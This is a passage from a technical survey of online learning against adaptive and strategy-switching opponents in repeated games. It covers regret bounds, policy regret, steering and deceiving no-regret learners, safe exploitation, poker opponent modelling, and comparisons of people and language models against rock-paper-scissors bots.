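
N may matter so much here because the number of situations the learner must plan for can grow exponentially with it. Against deterministic automata, the learner can work out from the moves so far which internal state each candidate would be in, or that the moves have ruled it out. Tit-for-Tat and Pavlov have two states each and Bully has one, so counting "ruled out" as an extra state for each gives at most 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. With 20 two-state automata there are up to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion.

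Planning can be hard with only one candidate strategy. Freund and colleagues prove that if a known opponent moves between its internal states at random, even approximating the best payoff is PSPACE-complete. The learner knows the opponent's full strategy but can't tell which state the opponent is in.

Clear differences between candidates help with computation as well as learning. Chen and colleagues show that if the learner knows all the processes and they are well separated, it can compute a nearly optimal plan in time exponential in the identification threshold, which is only logarithmic in N. With the numbers of states and moves, the separation and the tolerated shortfall fixed, the computing time therefore grows like a fixed power of N, far more slowly than 2^N.

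### The main bounds

The table below lists the main bounds, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The bounds can't be ranked by size alone because their benchmarks differ. For example, Hedge has a smaller bound than Fixed Share only because its benchmark is weaker. Some rows count rounds, T, and others count episodes, K.

Two rows concern learners in other situations. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) discusses a learner that never sees the opponent's moves. An earlier algorithm gives this learner regret of order K^(2/3) against a fixed opponent, but the argument fails if the opponent deviates even slightly from its strategy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) cites a lower bound of T^(2/3) on policy regret for a learner that sees only its own payoffs. Liu and colleagues prove that low policy regret is impossible without limits on how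 the opponent's and the benchmark's strategies use their memory and on how much the benchmark varies.

| Source or method | What the learner observes | Benchmark | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge (Freund and Schapire) | What every reply would have earned | Best single reply | √(T ln N) |
| Fixed Share (Herbster and Warmuth) | What every reply would have earned | Best reply in each phase | √(ℓT ln(NT/ℓ)) |
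| EXP3.S | Its own payoff | Best reply in each phase | √(NℓT) |
| TSMG (DiGiovanni and Tewari) | The opponent's moves | Best response in each phase | √(ℓT) + ℓ, without N, but the strategies must belong to a known family |
| MASTER (Wei and Luo) | Its own payoff and the state | Best response in each phase | √(ℓT), without N, but it grows with the number of states |
| Li and Stoltz | Its own payoff and a context | A player who must also infer the hidden state | T^(7/8) for a fixed number of hidden states |
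| Liu and colleagues, H unknown strategies | The opponent's moves | Best reply that looks only at the state and round | At least min(K, 2^H)/H |
| Liu and colleagues, N strategies | The moves, and the strategy after each episode | Best single reply of any kind | √K + √(NK) + N√K |
| Liu and colleagues, 2^H strategies | The moves, and the strategy after each episode | Best single reply of any kind | At least min(K, 2^H) |
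| Kwon and colleagues, 2021 | Which of N processes it faced, after each episode | Best single reply of any kind | √(NK) |
| Kwon and colleagues, 2023 | A weak hint before each episode | Best reply that uses the hint | K^(2/3), not exponential in N |
| *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* | None of the opponent's moves | Best response to one fixed opponent | K^(2/3) |
| *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* | Its own payoff | Best single move, counting the opponent's reactions | At least T^(2/3) |

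## When the opponent's switches depend on what the learner does

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the learner's moves don't affect when the opponent switches. If the opponent reacts to the learner, the learner's moves can cause a switch, and the opponent can switch at the moment that hurts the learner most.

### Probes that provoke a switch

Suppose a learner in the prisoner's dilemma knows that the opponent uses one of two strategies. One cooperates in every round. The other, grim trigger, cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever. The best response to the first is to defect, which earns 4 a round, and the best response to grim trigger is to cooperate, which earns 3. The learner can tell the two apart only by defecting, and against grim trigger a single defection limits it to 1 a round for the rest of the game.

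*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) cites unconditional cooperation and grim trigger as a pair of strategies against which no algorithm can guarantee the best response. A learner who never defects loses 1 point a round against the unconditional cooperator, and one who defects loses 2 points a round against grim trigger. If the learner runs the test with probability one third, its expected loss is two thirds of a point a round against either strategy. In a long game, no other plan has a smaller worst-case loss.

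The earlier calculation of how often to probe was based on a loss of 1 point per probe. Here a probe loses about 2 points in every remaining round, or nearly 2,000 in a game of 1,000 rounds. MDP-CL begins with random play, which would set off grim trigger almost at once.

### Switches timed to mislead

An opponent who knows how the learner detects switches can avoid detection. DriftER restarts after n wrong predictions in a row. Suppose n = 3 and, in rock-paper-scissors, the learner expects rock, so it plays paper. If the opponent repeats the sequence scissors, scissors, rock, the learner never makes three wrong predictions in a row. It keeps playing paper and loses an average of a third of a point per round, although playing rock would earn it two thirds of a point. If the opponent instead chose randomly each round, playing scissors with probability 2/3 and rock otherwise, it would trigger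 a restart after about seven rounds on average.

The opponent can do even better if it can predict every move the learner makes. Fictitious play has no randomness, so anyone who knows the rule and the history can calculate its next move. The table assumes that the learner plays rock when its estimates tie.

| Round | Rock, paper and scissors counted so far | Learner plays | Opponent plays |
|---|---|---|---|
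| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | Paper |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | Rock |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0 | Paper | Scissors |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | Rock | Paper |

From round 4 the cycle repeats, and the learner loses every round. The opponent has used each move equally often, so any fixed move would have earned 0. The same attack works against every learner whose next move is determined by the history, however well it models the opponent.

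Randomizing protects the learner because the opponent may know the probabilities but not the draw. Hedge, run on the three moves for 10,000 rounds, has a fixed-benchmark regret of at most 148 points. The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors add up to zero in every round, so at least one of them would have earned 0 or more overall. The learner's expected total is therefore at least −148, even against an opponent who knows its weights, while fictitious play would lose 10,000.

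This protection covers only the payoffs from the moves the opponent actually made. It doesn't show what the opponent would have done if the learner had played differently.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced a measure that includes the opponent's reactions. Write u_t(a_1, …, a_t) for the learner's payoff in round t after it has played the moves a_1 to a_t. Ordinary regret replaces only the current move and leaves the past as it was:

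$$R_{\text{ordinary}} = \max_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Policy regret replaces the whole sequence of moves:

$$R_{\text{policy}} = \max_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(y,\dots,y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

According to Arora and colleagues, the benchmark in ordinary regret describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to the learner's real moves while the learner secretly plays different ones. Over 1,000 rounds against Tit-for-Tat, ordinary regret and policy regret rank the same two learners in opposite order.

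| Learner's play | Earnings | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1,003 | 0 | 1,997 |

The learner that always defects makes the opponent defect too, and against a defector no other move would have earned more, so the learner has no ordinary regret. Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low regret this way, by making the alternatives look bad.

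They also prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. In a game with three moves, every learner has some move that it plays first with probability at least one third. An opponent can give the learner the worst possible payoff in every later round if it opens with that move, and the best if it opens with any other. The learner then loses about T/3 or more on average, while a player who repeated one of the other moves would lose nothing. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because its moves after the first round don't affect its payoffs.

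The proof needs an opponent who never forgets. If the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last m moves, a simple change to any low-regret algorithm is enough. The learner plays each chosen move for τ rounds in a row and passes only the average payoff to the algorithm. In each block, at most the first m rounds still reflect the moves before it. If the original algorithm has a regret of R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

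$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

If regret over J blocks is √J, m = 1 and there are 10,000 rounds, the best block length is about 32. The bound is then about 910, compared with about 100 for ordinary regret. The bound grows like T^(2/3), the same rate as the lower bound for learners who see only their own payoffs. Arora and colleagues extend the method to benchmarks that switch moves a limited number of times.

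Tit-for-Tat fits this condition with m = 1. Pavlov also looks back only one round, but it doesn't fit the condition for any m, because its next move depends partly on its own last move, which depends on earlier rounds. If a Pavlov player starts by cooperating, it cooperates exactly when the learner has defected an even number of times so far. A block of cooperation therefore earns either 3 or 0 a round, depending on all the learner's earlier moves, and the learner can infer little about the value of cooperating from the block's average.

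### Why no learner can handle every reactive opponent

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games*, prove that achieving no regrets is impossible if even one player is slightly responsive. Ordinary guarantees avoid this result only by treating the other players as unresponsive. In a 2010 working paper, they had already concluded that a measure that corrects for the opponents' reactions is not very useful, because no player can be sure of satisfying it.

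Learning can still fail when permanent punishments such as grim trigger are excluded. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) considers partners whose long-run response to each of the learner's fixed strategies is the same whatever happened earlier. Against such a partner, no mistake is permanent, and a learner who commits to a strategy for good eventually gets its full value. The paper shows that, even so, in some games every learning algorithm falls short of the best fixed strategy against some partner of this kind.

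The difficulty is how long each test has to last. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose one of two options every round, both earning 2 if their choices match and 0 if they don't, and Bob uses fictitious play. If Alice has played option 1 for 100 rounds, Bob will switch to option 2 only after she has played it 101 times. A test of 50 rounds earns her nothing, although she would earn 2 a round if she stayed with option 2 until Bob switched. The longer she has played one option, the longer a fair test of the other takes. In the proof, Bob keeps lengthening the commitment he requires, so every test that Alice is willing to run is too short.

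With payoffs between 0 and 1 and N moves for each player, the shortfall can be as large as about ½((N−2)/N)² per round. This is 0.06 for three moves and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows. Because Bob can use any strategy in the theorem, the result rules out a general method that needs no assumptions, but we can conclude little from it about an opponent who chooses among a few simple rules. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts only in ways that make sense for the shared goal.

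### Repeated policy regret and the limits that make it achievable

Earlier versions of policy regret compare the learner with a player who repeats one move forever. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) applied policy regret to games using this benchmark. In their 2026 paper on adaptive opponents, Liu and colleagues replace this measure with repeated policy regret, whose benchmark player can use conditional strategies and change them over time. In the comparison, the opponent responds to the moves the benchmark player would have made. Two Tit-for-Tat players have low repeated policy regret, as they should.

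Under the limits that Liu and colleagues prove necessary, the total change in the benchmark's strategy grows more slowly than T, and neither the benchmark nor the opponents remember the whole game perfectly. Limiting memory to the last m rounds doesn't work, because players can store information in their moves, as Pavlov does. The condition they use instead makes the past fade. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probabilities that a player gives to any move after them may differ by a factor no further from 1 than

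$$1 - \gamma^{L+1}$$

With γ = 0.5, the factor is at least 0.5 when the histories share no rounds, 0.97 when they share four and 0.999 when they share nine. Grim trigger fails this condition, and so does any permanent switch caused by a single move of the learner.

The condition can be very restrictive. One of their algorithms minimises a simpler measure, based on changing the learner's strategy in only one round at a time, and with two players it needs γ to be at most 1/8. Tit-for-Tat without mistakes fails the condition for every γ below 1. A noisy Tit-for-Tat player meets the 1/8 limit only if it errs at least 47 per cent of the time. At that minimum, it barely reacts to the learner, cooperating 53 per cent of the time after cooperation and 47 per cent after defection.

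Another of their algorithms works with opponents who change slowly, and it tolerates much stronger reactions. It requires only that players remember a fixed number of rounds, M, and give every move some minimum probability, so a Tit-for-Tat player with 10 per cent mistakes qualifies. It works as follows:

1. Treat the outcomes of the last M rounds as the state of a Markov game.
2. Choose how often each combination of state and moves should occur in the long run, instead of choosing the probability of each move directly. The learner's average loss is a simple weighted sum of these frequencies, which makes it much easier to minimise.
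3. Require the frequencies to fit the opponent's strategy. The learner finds out that strategy only after committing to its own, so it corrects the requirement after every round.

The corrections keep up only if the opponent changes little in total. The learner's average shortfall is at most ε once the number of rounds T is at least about Δ/ε⁴, where Δ is the sum of all changes in the opponent's and the benchmark's strategies. A sudden switch adds at most 1 to the opponent's part of Δ, so an opponent with few phases counts as slowly changing. If 20 switches each add 1 and the tolerated shortfall is 0.1, the formula gives at least 200,000 rounds, ignoring constants. The algorithm also uses the opponent's complete strategy for each round once the round is over, whereas an ordinary player sees only moves.

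### Steering a learner

The game of Chicken that DiGiovanni and Tewari use shows how an opponent can exploit a learner. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays 1** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Row plays 2** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If the column player always plays 2, a row player who learns the best response settles on 1 and earns 0.25, while the column player earns 1. A player's Stackelberg value is the highest payoff it can get by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random one, and letting the other player respond. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a player can earn arbitrarily close to this value per round against any learner with low fixed-benchmark regret, if none of the learner's moves is weakly dominated (never better than some mixture of the others). Low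 regret does not protect the learner from this, because the guarantee requires it to settle on the best response.

Deng and colleagues show that the opponent can't get more than its Stackelberg value if the payoffs always add up to the same total, if the learner has only two moves, or if the learner has low swap regret. Low swap regret means that the learner could not have gained much by replacing every use of one move with another. In the rounds in which such a learner played paper, for example, paper must have been nearly the best response to the opponent's average play in those rounds. The opponent could have got as much from those rounds by committing to that average. Hedge and EXP3 don't give this protection because they favour moves with the best past totals. Deng and colleagues construct games in which the learner has three moves and an opponent earns more per round on average than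 its Stackelberg value against such learners.

Ahmadi and colleagues give a small game in which a player gains a lot by deceiving a learner that uses fictitious play. The learner guesses which of two moves, a or b, the other player will make. It wins a point from the other player if it is right and loses a point if it is wrong, or it can pass for a tiny sure gain. A player who announces any fixed strategy earns at most 0. A deceiver can instead alternate b, a, b, a. After every odd round, b is one ahead in the learner's count, so the learner guesses b in the next round and the deceiver plays a. When the counts are level, the learner passes. The deceiver therefore wins every second round, for a deception bonus of about T/2 over T rounds.

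Forgetting old rounds can make this worse. A learner that counts only the last three rounds always guesses the deceiver's previous move, and loses every round once it has seen three. Forgetting helps against a single well-timed switch, but here the deceiver exploits the learner's belief that the order of moves doesn't matter. Hedge would lose little in this game, because the payoffs add up to almost zero.

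Finding the best way to deceive an opponent may require planning ahead. Ahmadi and colleagues describe another game in which always making the move that pays most in the current round earns 1 a round, while making a worthless move every second round earns an average of B/2 a round, where B can be arbitrarily large. They prove that finding a nearly optimal plan against fictitious play is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove a similar result for Hedge and related learners in games that aren't zero-sum. In zero-sum games, responding to such a learner's current probabilities earns within the learner's regret bound of what the best plan earns. The hardness results give these opponents little protection in practice, because they concern games with many moves, and Ahmadi and colleagues solve small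 games exactly.

Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) show in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that in almost any game where no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, at least one of two learners with low swap regret would earn significantly more by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead of learning.

### Opponents who repair their weaknesses

An opponent may also change because it learns from the mistakes that let the learner win. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* illustrates this with a game that starts with eight stones. Each player in turn removes one or two, and the player who takes the last one wins. The opponent opens by taking two. The learner can then take one or two, and it wins only if the opponent's next move is a mistake. Each time the opponent reaches a position, it becomes less likely to make the mistake there, so past wins overstate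 the learner's chance of winning the next game.

The learner practises for as long as it likes, then either picks a strategy for one game that counts or declines to pick. It should pick a strategy only if the chance of winning with it is at least q, and it accepts a probability ε of error. If the public record determines when the learner stops, the opponent knows when practice ends and can repair the weakness just before the game that counts. The paper proves that no such rule works, so the learner has to hide its stopping time by making it depend on a private random number.

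The paper's solution, SPAR, draws a secret threshold between 0 and 1 and adds up evidence that the strategy is good enough. The total can rise by at most ε per game, and the learner picks the strategy when the total passes the threshold. An opponent who repairs its weakness at the worst moment therefore catches the learner with probability at most ε.

Because of this limit, a cautious learner needs many practice games. The required number is proportional to q(1−q)/(εΔ²), where Δ is how far the strategy's initial chance of winning exceeds q. For q = 0.6 and Δ = 0.1, the formula gives 480 games when ε = 0.05 and 2,400 when ε = 0.01. If the limit on errors had to hold only against opponents who never change, about 72 and 111 games, respectively, would be enough. A learner protecting itself against opponents who change needs the larger numbers even when its opponent stays the same. The advantage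 also has to last that long, so for ε = 0.05 the chance of winning may fall by only about 0.0002 per game.

Any learner that tests on a fixed timetable faces the same danger. MDP-CL tests at the end of each window and TSMG at the end of each epoch, so an opponent who knows the timetable can switch just after the learner has committed to a strategy.

### Exploiting without risking the guaranteed payoff

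One response is for the learner to exploit the opponent only as far as it can safely be wrong. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) study this approach in *Safe opponent exploitation*. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe it as trying to profit from the opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing the learner at least the value of the game in expectation.

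In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that meets this standard cannot exploit its opponent at all. The equilibrium strategy has an expected payoff of 0 against every opponent, so playing it never gives the learner an expected profit to risk. If the learner favours paper in even one round, the opponent can play scissors in that round and the equilibrium strategy in every later round, which leaves the learner's expected total below 0.

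Safe exploitation is possible only if the opponent makes mistakes that lose points against the equilibrium strategy. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors can also pass, which gives the learner a point. After five passes, the learner can safely play paper five times against an opponent who seems to favour rock. If this was a trap and the opponent plays scissors each time, the learner ends up at 0, its guaranteed value. An opponent who loses on purpose can therefore win back only the points it gave away.

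A learner can exploit more by accepting a small possible loss. In rock-paper-scissors, playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 0.33, 0.43 and 0.23 loses at most 0.1 a round on average against any opponent. It earns 0.2 a round against one who always plays rock, a fifth of what always playing paper would earn. *Online Implicit Agent Modelling* also used poker responses with a limited possible loss.

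Jeary and Turrini note that the approach has succeeded in small two-player zero-sum games in which the player typically knows the equilibrium in advance, but that current methods of computing equilibria don't scale to games such as no-limit Texas hold'em. According to *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), most earlier methods provide either safety against deceptive opponents or effective exploitation when the opponent model is inaccurate, but not both.

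### Refusing to reward a bully

In games such as Chicken, a safety floor isn't enough. The row player can guarantee itself only 0.25, which is what it gets against a column player who always plays 2. If the two players took turns getting the better outcome, each would average 0.625.

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed their algorithm, LAFF, to make such insistence unprofitable. LAFF has several sub-algorithms, each suited to one kind of opponent:

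- An opponent with bounded memory uses one fixed conditional strategy and gives every move a positive probability. LAFF looks for the best response.
- A follower learns the best response to whatever LAFF does, provided that the result meets its standard of fairness. LAFF tries to lead it to a profitable outcome.
- An adversarial opponent can do anything. LAFF aims only for its guaranteed payoff.

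LAFF starts with the sub-algorithm that would earn the most if the opponent were of the matching kind. It keeps that sub-algorithm as long as its average payoff, plus an allowance that shrinks with time, is at least the payoff expected against that kind of opponent. Otherwise it moves to the next most promising sub-algorithm. If it finds evidence that the opponent is exploiting it, it switches to enforcing a fair outcome by punishing departures from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who breaks off mutual cooperation gains 1 point once and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so one round is enough to make the defection unprofitable.

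DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that LAFF's regret grows more slowly than T against all three kinds of opponent, with a different benchmark for each. They also prove that an opponent who tries to exploit LAFF has regret that grows in proportion to T. This second result deters only opponents who know about LAFF and choose their strategy accordingly. Against a column player who has truly committed to 2, refusing to give way earns the learner 0 instead of 0.25.

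LAFF also gives up most of the gains available from a switching opponent. An opponent who switches for its own reasons isn't in the bounded-memory class, because its strategy changes over time, and it isn't following the learner either. It therefore falls into the adversarial class, where LAFF guarantees only the payoff it could have secured without learning anything about the opponent.

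## Opponents outside the list: evidence from poker, people and language models

Most methods that keep a list of candidate strategies respond to the one that fits best, even when it fits poorly. They lack LAFF's guaranteed fallback payoff and BPR+'s test for unknown strategies.

### A poker library that does not fit

Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, measured how useful a list is when it contains the opponent's strategy and when it doesn't. Their main game was Leduc hold'em, in which each player can face 468 situations, defined by the player's own card, the public card and the betting so far. The learner sees the opponent's card only if nobody folds. The opponent never changes its strategy during a match.

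The library holds 48 strategies. Some opponents play one strategy from it throughout. Others, the mixers, pick one at random from a fixed subset before every hand. The outsiders have random probabilities for their actions in every situation, and Nguyen and colleagues checked that no mixture of library strategies could reproduce their play.

They compared several learners, of which these three matter most here:

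- Bayesian best response keeps a belief over the library and assumes that the opponent uses a single member in every hand.
- SLME estimates how often the opponent uses each member. It starts with equal weights, divides each past hand among the members according to how well they explain it, takes the average shares as the new weights, and repeats.
- OISR ignores the library and estimates the opponent's action probabilities directly, situation by situation. Where it has no evidence, it keeps a default.

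A small example shows why the first two differ. Suppose the library contains one player who chooses rock 90 per cent of the time and paper otherwise, and another who does the reverse. An opponent who picks between them at random every round plays rock half the time. Each rock multiplies the odds on the first player by nine and each paper divides them by nine, so once the opponent has played two more rocks than papers, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of the first player, which is the wrong description. SLME would settle near equal weights on the two players.

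Nguyen and colleagues report regret as a fraction of what a learner would lose by assuming that the opponent picks every legal action with equal probability. A score of 0 is perfect play, and 1 is no better than making that assumption. The table shows how many recorded Leduc hands each method needed to get below 0.07.

| Opponent | Bayesian best response | SLME | OISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays one library strategy | 5 | 47 | 4,680 to 46,800 |
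| Mixes library strategies | Never (0.07 to 0.15) | 47 | 4,680 to 46,800 |
| Outsider | Never | Never | 46,800 at most |

A good list therefore reduces the number of observations the learner needs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Against opponents outside the list, both library methods did about as badly as the learner with no prior knowledge, or worse, no matter how many hands they saw.

The recorded hands came from a learner that played at random. In a second test, the learner played 4,680 hands itself, updating its model and its response after each one. SLME's regret fell below 0.01 within 110 hands against opponents that the library could represent. Against opponents it could not represent, OISR's average regret was 0.49, while the two library methods and a simpler method without a library averaged between 1.6 and 3.9. Responding to a confident but wrong model led to more regret than having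 no model.

In this test, exploring with a random move in 10 per cent of its decisions raised OISR's average regret against outsiders from 0.49 to 1.4. Nguyen and colleagues prove that regret eventually vanishes if the learner explores enough, but 4,680 hands were too few to show this. The main reason for drift exploration is also missing here, because a fixed opponent makes no hidden switches to find.

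The outsiders are an extreme case, since nobody trying to win plays with random probabilities in every situation. Most real opponents probably fall between the library's strategies and pure noise, like the unfamiliar opponents that StratFormer and the 2013 poker portfolio faced.

SLME also weights every past hand equally, so it would wrongly treat an opponent who switches between long phases as one who plays a mixed strategy, much as the learner without resets did in the Bach-or-Stravinsky game. Nguyen and colleagues leave adaptive opponents to future work.

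### Learning the list during play

Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Social Learning*, tested learners against opponents who switch. One learner met three opponents in 1,000-round games with three moves per player. The opponents switched every 200 rounds and also had a 1 per cent chance of switching at random in each round.

Their method, ESL, keeps three behaviour types, each of which gives a probability for every move. It has a separate belief about each opponent, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every observed move. After every two observations, it also shifts the types towards the moves it saw, with the largest shift for the type it had considered most likely. The list of types therefore keeps changing, and all three opponents contribute to it.

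The most relevant comparison here is with a Bayesian learner that has the switch step described earlier but keeps its types fixed. Another learner also has fixed types but no switch step, and a fourth, online EM, re-estimates its types from the last 50 observations. Regret in the table is the total shortfall over the 100 rounds after each switch, compared with a player who knows the opponent's current move probabilities. Each figure is an average over ten runs of each of the four games in a family.

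| Learner | Cooperative games | Coordination games | Adversarial games | All 12 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESL | 102 | 203 | 184 | 163.0 |
| Online EM | 106 | 216 | 239 | 187.1 |
| Fixed types | 105 | 260 | 246 | 203.6 |
| Fixed types with switch step | 109 | 301 | 213 | 207.8 |

ESL beat the switch-aware learner by 45 points (95 per cent confidence interval 34 to 56). The switch-aware learner's fixed types were drawn at random and were unrelated to the opponents' real strategies, whereas ESL could correct its types. The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning types works better than knowing the right ones.

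In a further run, ESL started from the same random types and led by 49 points. The two learners with fixed types also shared a list in this run, and their regrets differed by only 0.24, with an interval from −14 to 14. The switch step apparently contributes little if the learner has no suitable type to switch to. The learner without the switch step also kept every type's probability at 0.0001 or higher, which works like a weak switch step.

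The switch-aware learner predicted the opponents' moves best but earned the least. Shukla and colleagues prove that such a mismatch is possible, using an example in which the learner's own moves determine what it can observe, as in shadowing. The mismatch in the experiment may have a simpler cause. The prediction measure heavily penalises confident mistakes, which favours cautious forecasts. But the learners picked moves at random with a preference for those that looked better, so a cautious forecast produced nearly random play.

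This response rule had a large effect on every method's regret. In a separate test, ESL chose the best-looking move 67 per cent of the time and had a regret of 158. When Shukla and colleagues made it choose that move 90 per cent of the time, its regret fell to 81. Part of ESL's lead might disappear if the other methods also chose their best-looking move more often. In one comparison where both methods were tuned, ESL had a regret of 87 and multiplicative weights, the rule behind Hedge, had a regret of 117. That comparison did not include Fixed Share.

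ESL's advantage also depended on how often the switch changed the best response. In controlled tests, the opponents switched once, by a small, medium or large amount. The large switch, from playing one move 80 per cent of the time to playing another 80 per cent of the time, changed the best response in 26 of 36 cases, and ESL's regret was 20, against 38 for the switch-aware learner. The medium switch changed it in 10 cases, and ESL's regret was 19, against 23 for the switch-aware learner, while online EM had slightly lower regret than both.

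The opponents had three real strategies, and the number of types mattered only if it was too small. ESL's regret rose from 163 to 176 with two types, and was 162 with five. A learner that doesn't know how many strategies to expect can apparently overestimate the number with little effect on regret, at least when the true number is three.

The opponents followed their schedules whatever the learner did, and the learner saw its opponent's move whenever they met. Because each type is only a set of move probabilities, ESL could not represent Tit-for-Tat or plan for how it would react to the learner's moves. Shukla and colleagues prove convergence only for a learner whose adjustments shrink over time, but the tested version kept them constant so that it could follow the opponent's switches.

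### People and language models against the same 15 bots

People come to a game without an explicit list of opponent strategies, though they have habits and expectations about how others play. Brockbank and Vul (2024) tested which patterns people can detect in an opponent's play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that 411 people played rock-paper-scissors in that experiment, in games of 300 rounds against 15 bots. Some bots chose each move based on the last few rounds, for example by playing whatever beats the person's last move, and followed their rule 90 per cent of the time. A player who knew the rule could have won about nine rounds in ten. The other bots looked for patterns in the person's moves and played to beat the move they predicted.

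Against bots with simple rules, people won far more often than the one round in three expected by chance. They did no better than chance against the three most complex rules. They won less often than chance against the two hardest pattern-seeking bots, so those bots were exploiting them. All the bots had fixed strategies, and the participants knew this, so they had no reason to watch for a switch.

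Wang and colleagues had four language models from 2025 play the same games. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, and they beat two of the three complex rules that people had missed. No player beat the most complex one. The three models also reached their best win rate sooner than people did, but people eventually reached a similar rate. The pattern-seeking bots did not exploit these models, which still scored only slightly above chance against the hardest two. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it cannot use a long history.

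To look for possible causes of these differences, they used a system called AlphaEvolve to write short programs that predict each player's next move. The best simple program for people counts how often the opponent has used each move, as fictitious play does. Such counts cannot represent a rule such as "beat the other player's last move". The programs for the two Gemini models count what the opponent plays after each of its own previous moves, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps a more detailed table.

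The program for people also has a second part, which records what each move has earned after each possible outcome of the previous round. This part could slowly discover such a rule by trial and error, which would fit the finding that people catch up with the models late in the game. The programs predict moves well, but Wang and colleagues don't claim that people or models think this way.

### A rule that looks unnatural

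Earlier models did much worse against fixed rules. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) matched six models from 2024 and early 2025 against two rock-paper-scissors bots. One bot repeats its move after a win and copies its opponent's last move after a loss. The other repeats its move after a loss and copies its opponent's last move after a win. The table gives average wins minus losses.

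| Player | Bot that stays after a win | Bot that stays after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | +12.3 | −6.3 |
| o1 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.7 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.0 | −20.3 |

The second bot is easier to beat. After the learner wins a round, the bot repeats its losing move, so the learner can keep winning by repeating its own move.

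The models probably lost to the second bot because they played as if it followed the more familiar pattern of the first, which, like many people, repeats a winning move and abandons a losing one. Suppose the learner has just won with paper against rock. The first bot will change to paper, so the learner should play scissors. The second bot will play rock again, which beats scissors. The same happens after the learner loses a round, so the best response to the first bot loses every round to the second. This would explain why GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 did well against the first bot and badly against the second.

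People may have beaten the second bot without understanding it, because their habit of repeating a winning move happens to be the best response. Zheng and colleagues used only fixed bots. The payoffs and rules also differ from those in the 15-bot games, so the two sets of results can't be compared on a single scale to measure progress between models.

### A program with 32 predictors

A language model can also prepare a strategy in advance instead of playing the game itself. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs that play 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In each of 20 iterations, the model wrote a program to beat a mixture of the earlier ones, usually after seeing their code or a description of it. Hennes and colleagues then tested the programs against 43 bots that people had written for programming competitions. None of these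 bots had been among the training opponents, though the model may have read about them.

Preparing against some opponents helped against others. Given a single attempt to write a program and no information about opponents, the model produced one that lost 614 points over 1,000 rounds to the bot that exploited it most. When the model also had descriptions of earlier programs, the worst loss in a single attempt averaged 67 points.

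The program with the best average score won 238 points per game, which would have placed it between second and third in the original competition. It combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. Some look for sequences of up to eight moves, some for repetition at fixed intervals, and some assume that the opponent is trying to predict the program. In every round the program does the following:

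1. Multiply each predictor's score by 0.985 and add 1 if its last prediction was right.
2. Let every predictor vote for the opponent's next move, with a weight equal to the fifth power of its score.
3. Play the move that beats the winner of the vote.

The fifth power makes the program settle quickly on one predictor, because a predictor with twice the score of another has 32 times its weight. The shrinking scores let it switch to another predictor later. If a predictor that has always been right drops to chance just as another goes from chance to always right, the second overtakes the first after about 46 rounds, however long the game has lasted.

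The scores give less weight to older rounds, but many of the predictors rely on counts of past moves that weight every round equally. After a switch, these predictors adjust as slowly as fictitious play. This delays the combined prediction unless another predictor detects the new pattern first and outvotes them.

Nobody tested the program on scheduled switches. A few of the 43 bots do change between internal strategies, including one that switches to whichever is most profitable, but Hennes and colleagues did not measure how fast the program follows such changes. Its score of 238 is from the best of several runs, chosen by its results on the test bots. The five runs of the same version averaged 168. Gemma 3 27B, an open language model that predicted the opponent's next move afresh in every round, averaged 193.

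### People and a model after a real switch

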